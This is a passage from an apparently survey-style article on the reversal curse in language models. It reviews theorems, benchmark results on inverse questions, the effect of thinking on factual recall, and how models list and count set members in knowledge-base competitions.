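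Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) had already proved a similar result for three-token sentences in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*. (They are a different group from Zhu, Liu and colleagues, who ran the experiments on fathers and sons.) Their training text states many other pairs in both orders, but the network still does not learn to reverse the pairs it sees in only one order. In their Theorem 3, the probability of the correct answer approaches 1 for sentences in the training text and never exceeds 1/M for the unseen reversals, where M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

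In that network the next token depends only on the first token of the sentence, because the relation, which is the last token before the answer, pays no attention to itself. The network therefore cannot apply a rule about what the relation implies, and the two-way examples could hardly have taught it one. Training also adjusts each weight in the table separately. The proof by Ma and colleagues is more informative because their table is the product of two trainable matrices, so a change to one entry can spread to others. In their proof, the zeros result from training rather than from how the network was set up.

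Zhu, Huang and colleagues also tested networks the theorem doesn't cover. They trained one with 24 layers on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one order. Averaged over ten runs, it gave the missing reversals no more probability than a uniform random guess would, and the corresponding weights stayed near zero.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested the central claim on pretrained models. They used training methods that hide words and make the model restore them, which can give it practice at predicting the first entity from the second. On the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues, models trained with two such methods scored 86.4% and 45.0% on inverse questions. When the training never hid the first entity, both scores fell to 0%. The same happened on two other datasets.

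Even the models that could answer in both directions seemed to store each direction as a separate fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the network's internal states when answering a forward question and its inverse, and found them far apart. Under one of the methods, a simple classifier could not distinguish pairs made of a fact and its reversal from pairs of unrelated facts. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated link remains possible. If the finding holds, training on both orders gives a model something like a second index in a database, which takes up extra storage.

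### Inverting a fact by forward lookups

A model that has learned only the forward direction still has enough information to answer an inverse question. Bayes' rule, a standard identity in probability, gives the missing quantity:

p(Ada | Bergen) = p(Bergen | Ada) × p(Ada) / [sum over every person x of p(Bergen | x) × p(x)]

Training has taught the model the forward probabilities on the right. The sum is the difficulty because it has a term for every person who might have been born in Bergen. With 100,000 people, answering one inverse question takes 100,000 forward lookups, one for each person's birthplace. At 20 tokens per lookup, the prompts total 2 million tokens, compared with about 20 for the inverse question itself.

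The scan also needs a list of the people, which has to come from somewhere else because the model cannot enumerate what it has stored. This argument uses elementary probability and is not a theorem about any kind of network. It applies to a model that has only forward facts. A model that had also learned the inverse facts could answer in one step.

Each multiple-choice question in Lin and colleagues' study listed four people, so the models had only those four to scan. An open question is the same task without the list.

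A scan through a list of people can stop at the first match if there is only one answer and every lookup is perfectly reliable, so on average it checks half the list. A query for a set of people must check the whole list, because the last person may belong to the set. Kitouni and colleagues give the example of a model that has memorized a database of soccer players in which each name comes before the player's position and nationality. Asked for all players of a given nationality, the model may produce names that don't qualify, because it never had to predict a name from such attributes. An aggregate query, such as counting the people born in Lyon, also requires a full scan, because it must include every match.

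Narrowing the list first shortens the scan. Someone looking for natives of Bergen could check only people with Norwegian names, but would miss Ada Lindqvist if the filter excluded Swedish surnames. Any name the filter drops by mistake will be missing from the final answer, and the later lookups can't reveal the omission.

### What small error rates do to a long scan

Forward lookups are never perfectly reliable. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 people were born in Bergen, and a forward test accepts 95% of them and wrongly accepts 0.1% of everyone else. (These rates are invented for illustration.) The scan returns about 195 names, of which 95 are correct and about 100 are wrong. Only 49% of the list is correct, and the count is nearly double the true number. Completeness is still 95%, and F1 is 0.64.

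The next table applies the same test to sets of other sizes, always among 100,000 people. The figures are averages.

| True matches | Correct names returned | Wrong names returned | Precision | Count returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% | 101 |
| 100 | 95 | 100 | 49% | 195 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 99 | 91% | 1,049 |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 90 | 99% | 9,590 |

The test is equally good in every row, but precision is poor for small sets because non-matches greatly outnumber matches, as in medical screening for rare diseases. To reach 90% precision with 100 true matches, the test could wrongly accept at most about one non-match in 9,500.

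The count is too high for small sets and too low for large ones. At about 1,960 true matches, the scan misses 98 people and wrongly includes 98 others, so the count is right even though the list has errors.

Ranking the candidates helps when there is only one answer. If the model gives Bergen a probability of 0.9 as Ada's birthplace and 0.001 as everyone else's, Ada ranks first. By Bayes' rule, though, the probability that she is the answer is only about 0.9% if all 100,000 people were equally likely beforehand, because the small probabilities for the other 99,999 add up to about 100. When the number of answers is unknown, the ranking doesn't show where to stop.

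Real errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose the 100,000 people were born in 200 cities, 500 in each, and a model gets 95% of birthplaces right. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over the cities, each city's list has 475 correct names and 25 wrong ones, a precision of 95%. But a model may answer with a famous city when it hasn't learned a birthplace. If it answers "London" for all 5,000 or so of these people, London's list has its 500 natives and 4,975 wrong names, a precision of 9%. The other 199 lists contain no wrong names, but each is missing about 25 people. Forward accuracy is about 95% in both cases, so it is a poor guide to the quality of any particular list.

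### Storing the whole set

Instead of scanning, a model can learn the inverse facts directly, so that "Lyon is the birthplace of" leads to the right names in one step. This takes more capacity when there are many right names. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) studies the last stage of a language model, which turns an internal vector into a probability for every token. It proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of different contexts this stage can store falls in proportion to 1/k when each context has k equally likely next tokens. An answer shared equally among 100 names therefore takes up about as much capacity as 100 facts with one answer each.

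Storing a table of birthplaces in both directions would roughly double the storage, which is not prohibitive. If 100,000 people were born in 200 cities, storing 500 names for each city takes about as much room as storing one city for each person.

Zucchet and colleagues also derived a limit on the size of the set. To represent every possible set of k equally likely tokens exactly, the internal vector needs at least 2k numbers. A model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers could therefore do this for sets of up to 2,048 tokens, fewer than the number of people born in many towns. This bound applies to a single prediction. A model writing out a list needs to predict only one new correct name at a time, so it can avoid the limit if it keeps track of the names it has already written.

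Ambiguous answers are also slower to learn. Each training sentence contains only one of the k names, and in the analysis, learning initially proceeds at a rate proportional to 1/k. Inverse questions with several answers would therefore be harder than those with one, even for a model that had seen every fact in both orders.

### What larger models add

The theorems describe small networks trained on isolated sentences. Large pretrained models differ in several ways, and the most important may be their training text. Berglund and colleagues point out that both orders of a fact often appear in the same document. A text might introduce Valentina Tereshkova as the first woman to travel to space, then say that "as the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova later became" a prominent party member. The second sentence directly trains a model to predict the name from the description, so a correct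 answer to the inverse question does not contradict the theorems.

Kitouni and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia passages in which one entity always came before the other. Afterwards it answered 21% of forward questions and about 5% of inverse ones. But it had also answered about 5% of the inverse questions before fine-tuning, which suggests that its earlier training text had stated some of these facts in reverse.

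Larger networks can also learn a structure that the one-layer proofs rule out. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained 12-layer networks on 1,000 invented families of ten people. The training text included all eight kinds of relation for half of the families and left out every "father" and "mother" sentence for the other half. The missing facts could be inferred from the others. For example, if A's husband is B and B's son is C, then C's father is B.

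The researchers trained 27 networks, varying the weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each training step. All 27 reproduced the training text perfectly. With weak decay, they consistently failed on the missing facts. With stronger decay, some reached nearly 100% accuracy on them, while others with the same decay still failed, depending on the random starting point.

Inside a successful network, the researchers could describe each relation with a matrix that scored how well any two people fitted it. Transposing a matrix, which swaps its rows and columns, gave the inverse relation, so the "husband" matrix could be used to find wives. The network with the small table of Ada and Elif could not do this, so it could use only the table's columns, although the answer was in the Bergen row.

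The result shows that left-to-right training does not always prevent a network from inferring reversed facts, but it is weaker evidence about birthplaces on the web. Family members shared a family name, leaving only three candidates for each relation, so a network could guess correctly about a third of the time without knowing who was related to whom. Each missing fact also had several related facts around it, and half of the families showed the complete pattern. A sentence about an obscure person's birthplace has much less support, and Kim and colleagues did not test that case. The result fits Lampinen and Chaudhry's finding that fine-tuned models could reverse facts that were part of a larger structure.

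Released models can also think before they answer, which none of the proofs account for. A model asked who was born in Bergen can list a few Norwegians and recall each one's birthplace in the forward direction. This can succeed only if the right name is on that short list. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helped most with inverse questions and with obscure facts.

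## Inverse questions put to released models

Released models answer far more inverse questions correctly than the near-zero scores in the controlled experiments would suggest. Outsiders can't check whether the training text stated a real fact in one order or both, so tests on such facts measure how often models answer inverse questions correctly but are weaker evidence about why they fail.

### GPT-4 in 2023

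Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It gave the right name 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of a celebrity and a parent. They then asked it to name a child of each parent, ten times per parent. It named the celebrity at least once for 33% of the parents, and in 28% of all attempts.

The 79% is GPT-4's forward accuracy on every parent the researchers asked about, while the 33% is its reverse accuracy only on the pairs it had just answered correctly in the forward direction. Its forward accuracy on those pairs was 100% by construction, so the real drop is from 100% to 33%.

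Some of that drop may have nothing to do with direction. One of the study's prompts involves the actor Aaron Taylor-Johnson, whose mother is called Sarah Johnson. Many women share that name, so a question asking for Sarah Johnson's child is ambiguous. A parent may also have several children, which is why the researchers allowed ten tries. They also worried that OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, so they repeated the test on Meta's first Llama models, which had no such training. Those models were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Because the training text was unknown, Berglund and colleagues called their conclusions tentative.

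Allen-Zhu and Li tested GPT-4 on 2,873 pairs of consecutive sentences from Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, each sentence 50 to 300 characters long. Given one sentence, GPT-4 had to produce either the next or the preceding one. It gave the next sentence correctly 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. Ambiguity can't explain the gap, because a sentence that long almost always identifies one place in the book. Every copy of the novel prints the sentences in the same order, so this test resembles the one-directional training in the controlled experiments. Facts about a celebrity's family, by contrast, appear in both orders in interviews, obituaries and fan pages.

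GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by using the verse numbers. Websites sometimes print the number before the verse and sometimes after it, so a model can learn to go from text to number and from number to text. Allen-Zhu and Li don't count this as an inverse query, since each step is a forward query.

They also hid one character in each of 2,244 common four-character Chinese idioms. GPT-4 had great difficulty when the first character was missing, though they expected someone with a middle-school education to score above 80% on this task. In May 2024, GPT-4 and Llama 3 still failed on examples of inverse questions.

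### A larger test on Wikipedia facts

The 2023 tests could not distinguish facts that a model had never stored from facts that it had stored but could not produce. Calderon and colleagues designed the WikiProfile benchmark to make this distinction. They started with the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out names, dates and other items that the preceding text narrowed to a single answer, wrote questions about them, and checked the questions against Google Search. If Gemini rejected any question about a fact, the researchers dropped that fact. After this and a final check by hand, 2,150 of 5,000 candidate facts remained.

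Each fact has ten questions. Wikipedia's article on the Scottish band Love and Money, for example, explains that three former members of the group Friends Again formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The questions about this fact take the following forms:

| What it tests | What the model gets | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The article's opening, cut off just before "Bobby Paterson", to continue | 1 |
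| Encoding | The same opening, followed by a question asking for the bassist | 1 |
| Forward recall | A question naming the band and asking for the bassist | 2 |
| Inverse recall | A question naming the bassist and asking for the band | 2 |
| Recognition | Each of the four recall questions, with four possible answers | 4 |

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either encoding test, and as known if it passes all four recall questions. A model recalls a fact in one direction if it passes both versions of the question for that direction. The researchers ran 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without thinking, and collected more than four million answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them. GPT-5 also graded a sample, and the two graders agreed on 98.2% of the answers in it.

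These are the results for six of the models, as percentages of all the facts:

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 57.0 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 66.1 | 76.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

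GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but falls short of the 95 to 98% that Calderon and colleagues report for the strongest models. It also scores below the older GPT-4.1. In the Gemma family, larger models encoded far more facts than smaller ones.

The effect of direction shows up when the comparison covers only encoded facts. GPT-5 without thinking recalled 82.9% of them in the forward direction and 74% in the inverse direction. All the other models except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on inverse questions. The published figures imply that of every 100 facts GPT-5 had encoded, it failed only the inverse questions on about 18, only the forward questions on about 9, and both on about 8. The reversal curse can't explain the forward-only failures.

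Rewording a question made no detectable difference. The researchers ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions close to Wikipedia's phrasing with more conversational ones, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests.

A fact's obscurity mattered more than the direction of the question. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group but only 63.3% in the second. That 21-point difference is more than twice GPT-5's 9-point gap between direct and inverse questions.

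### Why the gap may be larger than nine points

An inverse question often needs an added clue to have exactly one answer. Calderon and colleagues give the example of *There's Still Tomorrow*, a film that premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. Many films could have premiered there, so the inverse question must also name the director, Paola Cortellesi. A model can then get from the director to the film and hardly needs the festival. Where the added clue makes the question easier, the score includes some questions that the model answered without reversing the fact being tested. The gap between direct and inverse questions might be wider if the inverse questions gave only the later item.

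Conversely, the comparison might favor forward questions. Both encoding tests ask for the same answer as the forward questions, so restricting the comparison to encoded facts might select facts that are easier to recall in that direction. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis on all the facts, and inverse questions were still substantially harder. The pattern also held when they compared answers of the same type, such as people with people or places with places.

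### Recognizing an answer and producing one

When the models chose from four options, nine of the 13 did better on inverse questions than on forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the association in both directions and fail only when they have to produce the answer themselves. They compare this to a person who can't recall a name but recognizes it immediately.

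The options give a model another way to find the answer. For the inverse question about Bobby Paterson, they are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. Friends Again appears in the question as the band the other founders had left, so even a reader who knows nothing about Scottish music can rule it out. A model can then recall who formed each remaining band, which is the direction in which Wikipedia gives the fact, and pick the one that fits.

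The models that Lin and colleagues trained on invented celebrities chose well among names only when the training text had put names first. A model that stored every Wikipedia fact in the forward direction only could therefore do about as well on inverse multiple-choice questions as on forward ones. WikiProfile has no equivalent of Lin's description-first group, because the researchers don't know in which orders the rest of the web states each fact. The multiple-choice scores show that the models have some information linking the two entities, but not that they store the link in both directions.

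### How thinking helps

Thinking raised GPT-5's score on inverse questions by 19 points, to about 93%, and on forward questions by 12 points, to about 95%, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. These gains count the facts that GPT-5 recalled only with thinking but don't subtract any that it recalled only without thinking, so its actual accuracy with thinking is probably a little lower.

It isn't obvious why thinking should help with a question like "Where did Oasis play their first show?", which has no intermediate steps to work out. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. Thinking might only make the answers more varied, which raises the chance that one of eight tries is right. It might let the model deduce the answer from other facts, or it might help the model recall a fact it has already stored.

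Thinking made the models trained to do it right more consistently, which more variety in their guesses can't explain. Google's Gemma models, which reasoned step by step only because they were prompted to, became more likely to get at least one of the eight answers right but less likely to get most of them right, as one would expect if thinking only varied their guesses. In the models trained to think, thinking also recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those it hadn't encoded. This favors the third explanation, though not decisively, because a model that has never stored a fact probably also lacks many of the related facts from which it might have deduced it.

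Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the mechanism by altering the models' thinking. They used 1,000 hard factual questions from the SimpleQA Verified benchmark and 1,000 simpler ones from EntityQuestions, which inserts names into fixed templates. With thinking switched on, models found correct answers that 100 attempts without it had missed. Thinking didn't help noticeably more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, although the benchmark had few multi-step questions.

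Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Although this filler contains no information about the question, it raised accuracy over no thinking from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the benefit didn't come only from being in thinking mode. The model runs a further calculation for each extra token, and its answer can draw on the results. They call this a computational buffer. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then shrank, and no length of filler fully matched real thinking.

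The content of the thinking also matters. Another model extracted the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had mentioned while thinking, leaving out any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. The researchers then put these facts in the prompt and asked Gemini the question again with thinking off. Accuracy was considerably higher than with filler of similar length, an effect they call factual priming.

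One question asked for the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking first, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla. Given a list of the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra, but given meaningless filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. The list helps much as verse numbers helped GPT-4 with the Bible, because texts that list the kings in order name the ninth just before the tenth.

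Priming might especially help models answer inverse questions, because these questions leave out the text that usually came before the answer in training. The encoding tests in WikiProfile supply that text, and models do much better on them. When a model thinks, it may be writing a rough substitute for the missing passage. Gekhman and colleagues did not separate their questions by direction, so they did not test this.

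### When the thinking contains false facts

A model that primes itself with facts can also prime itself with false ones. Gekhman and colleagues generated 100 thinking texts for each question and had a model with web search check every fact in them. This table gives the share of final answers that were correct:

| Thinking text | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Every fact correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
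| At least one false fact | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Hard questions probably lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, which would produce a gap like this even if the false facts did no harm. The researchers therefore compared texts about the same question, plotting each question's accuracy after false facts against its accuracy after correct ones and fitting a line. The slope was 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.86 on the other, where 1 would mean no effect. Random noise in the accuracy figures also flattens a fitted line, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. An attempt that goes wrong early may also produce both a false fact and a wrong answer without one causing the other.

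Gekhman and colleagues then simulated keeping only the thinking texts whose facts were all correct. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This filtering is of little use to users, since anyone who can check the intermediate facts with a search engine could look up the answer. They suggest that developers could instead reward models during training for thinking that contains correct facts.

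### Training models to search their memory

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that models don't use thinking as well as they could when recalling facts. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on TriviaQA from 90.8% to 91.5%, a small but statistically significant gain, even though the model was already thinking before it answered.

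They then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, on TriviaQA using reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded only the final answer.

| Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions (real Google searches) | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (needs two or more facts) | 25.5% | 27.6% |
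| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The gain was largest on the kind of question used for training, and on SimpleQA it was too small to distinguish from chance. The average thinking text grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in its content. Often the correct answer just appeared earlier. Some of the gain may therefore come from better guessing, though they consider guessing well and reasoning well hard to separate. They did not test inverse questions.

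Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested inverse questions on facts whose order they controlled. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on Berglund's invented celebrities, 60 of whom appeared only with the name before the description. They also trained the model to produce random names from the collection, so that it could at least guess each name. They then showed it a few examples of useful thinking and applied reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to inverse questions about 30 of the 60, and tested it on the other 30.

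A model fine-tuned on the facts but not trained to think in this way failed the inverse questions even when allowed 16 attempts. The model trained to think did well above chance, but its accuracy on a single attempt stayed low, and it did much worse than a model that had all the training sentences in its prompt.

The published example of a successful attempt shows that the model had learned to recall people one at a time and compare each person's description with the question. Asked to name the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the Kraken, it recalls Cassidy Hammond, the architect of a floating city, and rejects her because she isn't a diver. It then rejects Tessa Montgomery, a hoverboard racer, and goes through well over a dozen more names. It considers both Hammond and an author named Maxwell Alderwood twice, because it keeps no list of the people it has ruled out.

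Every step in this search is forward recall, so the model scans the celebrities without ever reversing a fact. Chaudhry and colleagues point out that the model may never think of the right name, or may think of it but misremember the description and reject the name. The scan can sometimes succeed with 120 celebrities in the collection, but to answer a question about a real free-diver, the model would have to come up with the right name from a much larger pool.

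In a second experiment, the facts were about invented categories and followed the pattern of "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded". Training the model to think helped a lot when it could reach a reversed fact by combining other facts. It also helped with a second set of facts left out of the reinforcement learning. When direct reversal was the only way to the answer, the model did much worse than one that could read the facts in its prompt.

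### Is it a failure of recall?

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a problem of recall rather than a missing association. For well-known facts, this is largely right in practice. If GPT-5 can answer an inverse question after thinking, without documents or tools, its parameters already held enough information to find the answer.

The evidence about how the fact is stored is weaker, because both encoding tests run forward. Calderon and colleagues did not write inverse versions, because the Wikipedia passage often contains the answer, frequently as the page title. A model therefore counts as having encoded the fact about Love and Money if it can get from the band to the bassist, whether or not anything in its parameters leads directly from the bassist to the band. If models store the two directions as separate entries, as Coda-Forno and colleagues found in their experiments,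 a model could pass the encoding test and still lack the entry that an inverse question needs.

Facts that the web states in both orders could then explain much of GPT-5's score on inverse questions. Suppose a model can't reverse facts at all, but its training text states three-quarters of the Wikipedia facts in both orders. It would answer about three-quarters of the inverse questions directly, close to the 74% that GPT-5 scored. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on fathers and sons, networks trained on both orders did almost equally well in both directions. With thinking, a model could recover many of the remaining facts by proposing candidates and checking them in the forward direction, as Gemini did with the invented celebrities. GPT-5's search would be easier, since a question about a bassist and his former bandmates suggests only a few bands. Nobody has shown that GPT-5 works this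 way, but the results fit this account as well as they fit Calderon's.

To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need real facts that the training text states in only one order. Berglund and colleagues suggested looking for such facts in the training text of open models, but OpenAI and Google don't publish their models' training text. Chaudhry and colleagues come closest, using facts they control. In their experiment, thinking recovered only a small part of what the model could do when the sentences were in its prompt.

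The answer matters most for obscure facts, but the facts in WikiProfile are relatively prominent, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. On the least visited fifth of the pages, Gemini 3 Pro knew 63% of the encoded facts directly, and thinking added 20 points. Even those pages are public, and other websites copy and summarize them. A fact that appears once, in a local newspaper or a company's staff directory, is far less likely to be stated in the other order as well. The newest models they tested are Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, so later models may score differently.

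## Lists and counts from memory

WikiProfile's questions don't measure how well GPT-5 or Gemini can make a list. To make one, a model also has to add a member of the set that it hasn't already written at each step, and stop at some point.

### How a model writes a list

In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) examined how two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, write short lists. They prompted the models for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. A reply counted as correct only if all three items matched the reference data.

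| Request | Number of subjects | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cities in a country | 168 | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Three songs by an artist | 2,077 | 12.6% | 9.9% |
| Three films with an actor | 8,790 | 14.6% | 11.0% |

These scores probably understate what the models know. Many of the artists and actors were obscure, some of the reference data was out of date, and the matching was exact, so "Mission: Impossible" counted as wrong if the reference list had only "Mission: Impossible - Fallout". But the test was easy in one respect, because it accepted any three correct songs and so measured precision, not completeness.

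A transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current position, and a feed-forward network then processes that position on its own. Yan and Jia measured how much each part of each layer raised or lowered the scores of particular words just before the model wrote its next item. When asked for three cities in China, both models gave Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. On Yan and Jia's account, the model arrives at the third city like this:

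1. In the middle layers, attention copies information about China to the current position.
2. From the middle layers on, the feed-forward networks raise the scores of all three cities together, including the two already in the list.
3. From about layer 28 of 32, attention looks back at Beijing and Shanghai in the reply and lowers their scores, and the feed-forward networks strengthen this effect.
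4. Guangzhou now has the highest score, so the model writes it.

The network runs the same cycle for every item. Each time, the scores of answers already written rose again before they fell. This didn't fit the other possibility Yan and Jia had considered, in which different parts of the network retrieve a different answer at each step.

They also tested the account by interfering with the network. Adding random noise to the country's name or to the earlier answers disrupted the next answer. Restoring the network's normal activity at certain points raised the probability of the right answer by about 0.55 or more. When the researchers stopped the model from attending to its earlier answers, the feed-forward networks also contributed less to new ones. Earlier answers therefore help the model recall later ones, although the country's name helps more.

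Yan and Jia list several limits. Their method reads the middle of the network as if it were the last layer, which is less reliable for early layers. They used one prompt wording per model and dataset, and could not always separate recalling a fact from amplifying one already recalled. They also analyzed only the replies in which all three items were correct, which for songs was about one in nine. The results therefore don't show what happens inside a model when it adds a false name. They also don't quite show that a model raises "all" the answers, because the researchers tracked only the three it went on to write.

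### Deciding that a list is finished

The mechanism Yan and Jia describe has no step that tests whether the list is complete. Their prompts always asked for three items, so the models only had to stop after the third. Suppressing earlier answers prevents repetition but doesn't indicate how many members are left.

When a prompt doesn't say how many items to list, the model presumably predicts the end of the list the same way it predicts any other token. It stops when an ending is more likely than another item, which may depend on how long such lists usually are in the training text. Suppose a model names Ada, Bruno and Farid as the staff of Halden Optics and then stops. It may have stopped because it has no strong fourth candidate, or because many lists have three items. The reader can't tell from the list whether the company has only three employees.

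### Scoring whole answer sets

Bui and colleagues built REAP for a shared task in a series of competitions that have scored models on complete answer sets since 2022. The series was called LM-KBC until 2025. *Prompting as Probing*, a 2022 entry, reports that the first edition covered 12 relations, with average set sizes ranging from 0.32 for a company's parent organization to 7.42 for a person's professions.

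The 2023 LM-KBC challenge had 21 relations and two tracks. One track allowed only models with fewer than a billion parameters and no supporting text, while the other allowed any model and any context (*LLM2KB*, 2023). LM-KBC's *Knowledge Base Construction from Pre-trained Language Models* gives the winners' average F1 scores as 0.323 and 0.701, respectively. The higher score does not measure memory alone, because the rules let that system use documents.

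Later editions were strictly closed-book. Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues (2025), in *LM-KBC 2025*, required all participants to use Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on six relations. They drew the answers from Wikidata, a public database, and chose subjects so that about half were popular and half obscure. The 2026 contest, which moved to a workshop on automated knowledge base construction (AKBC, 2026), kept the six relations and allowed any openly published models with up to 32 billion parameters in total, but no further training. The next table shows the best of the five systems entered in 2025 and the REAP system from 2026.

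| Relation | Correct answers per subject | Best F1 in 2025 | REAP's F1 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries sharing a land border | none to several | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stock exchanges where a company trades | none to several | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| City where a person died | none or one | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Area of a place | one number | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Spectator capacity of a venue | one number | 0.15 | 0.23 |
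| Winners of an award | up to hundreds | 0.18 | 0.37 |

The difference between the two columns does not measure a year's progress, because REAP's model was three times as large and the 2026 organizers corrected the reference answers and renamed 51 ambiguous subjects. REAP was not among the three winning systems, so other teams may have done better. Within each column, models did best on land borders and badly on award winners. Land borders make short lists, and web pages are likely to mention each border from both sides, as in articles on France and on Spain. Venue capacity was among the hardest relations even though it has a single answer, because the 5% tolerance is strict and models often confuse a venue with a larger one of a similar name.

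Bui and colleagues got their scores on long lists by splitting each list into parts. For each award, their REAP prompts start with a general question, followed by four about successive periods (up to the 1970s, the 1980s and 1990s, the 2000s and 2010s, and 2020 onward) and one about less prominent or non-Western winners. For land borders, the model is prompted to check the east, west, south and north in turn. When the researchers removed this splitting, F1 for awards on their validation data dropped from 0.25 to zero. There were only ten awards, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a drop to zero is hard to explain as noise.

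Splitting the question by decade may help because text about a prize often groups winners by year. The decade acts as a cue for recalling them, a little like the verse numbers GPT-4 used to locate passages in the Bible. Splitting also makes each list shorter, but it doesn't give the model a way to check whether each decade's list is complete.

Language models struggle to list the members of well-defined sets, even small ones. *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,183 questions that ask for every member of a fixed set, such as the 88 constellations that astronomers recognize. Half of the sets have 12 members or fewer. Eleven open models had F1 scores between 5 and 37 out of 100, with Llama 3.3 70B the highest. Qwen3.5-27B scored 12.2, lower than the much smaller Gemma 3 4B at 16.5, which suggests that the scores may depend on how a model replies as well as what it remembers.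 Zhang and colleagues did not run this part of the test on the strongest commercial models.

### When the correct answer is an empty list

Both competitions include many subjects for which the correct answer is empty, such as island countries with no land borders, private companies that trade on no exchange and living people, who have no city of death. AKBC's rules also require an empty answer when a person has died but no city is known. The score therefore does not show whether a model gave an empty answer because the person is alive or because it could not recall a city.

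The 2025 results show how strongly these cases affect the scores. For city of death, the organizers' baseline system had a completeness of 0.65 but a precision and an F1 of only 0.08. The scorer evidently gives full marks for completeness whenever there is nothing to find, whatever the reply. The baseline named a city for nearly everyone and was right for about 8 of the 100 people. The other 57 points of completeness came from people whose correct answer was an empty list. A program that returned an empty list for everybody would therefore have scored about 0.57 on this relation, slightly above the 0.56 of the best system in the contest.

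An empty reply also gets a perfect precision score. One of the 2025 systems scored 0.70 for precision on award winners and zero for completeness, as a system would if it left seven of the ten lists blank and got the other three entirely wrong. High precision is weak evidence that a system's answers are good if it often declines to answer.

REAP's check for empty answers requires the model to state whether a person is alive before naming a city of death, and to consider whether a company is private before naming a stock exchange. Without this check, F1 on the validation data fell from 0.50 to 0.36 for city of death and from 0.76 to 0.57 for stock exchanges. Like the answer, the check depends on the model's memory, so a model that has stored nothing about an obscure person can still misjudge whether an answer exists.

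### Knowledge hidden by the answer format

Some answers marked wrong in these tests are correct but worded differently from the reference answer. For example, a strict scorer rejected a model's answer of "marble" for the material of the Washington Square Arch in New York, because the reference answer was "Tuckahoe marble". Constrained decoding, which limits a model to names from a fixed list, removes many such mismatches. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* applies it to 19,137 questions that have two correct answers on average. After each complete name, the model either adds a separator and starts another name or ends the reply.

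The size of the list affects the result, so the researchers ran the test in two ways. In one, the list held all 3.6 million names in the database that could answer any of the question types. In the other, a program first narrowed the list to names that occur with the relation being tested, such as names of materials.

| F1 on the questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 20.8 | 32.3 |
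| Only names from the full list | 29.1 | 35.8 |
| Only names of the right kind | 33.0 | 46.0 |

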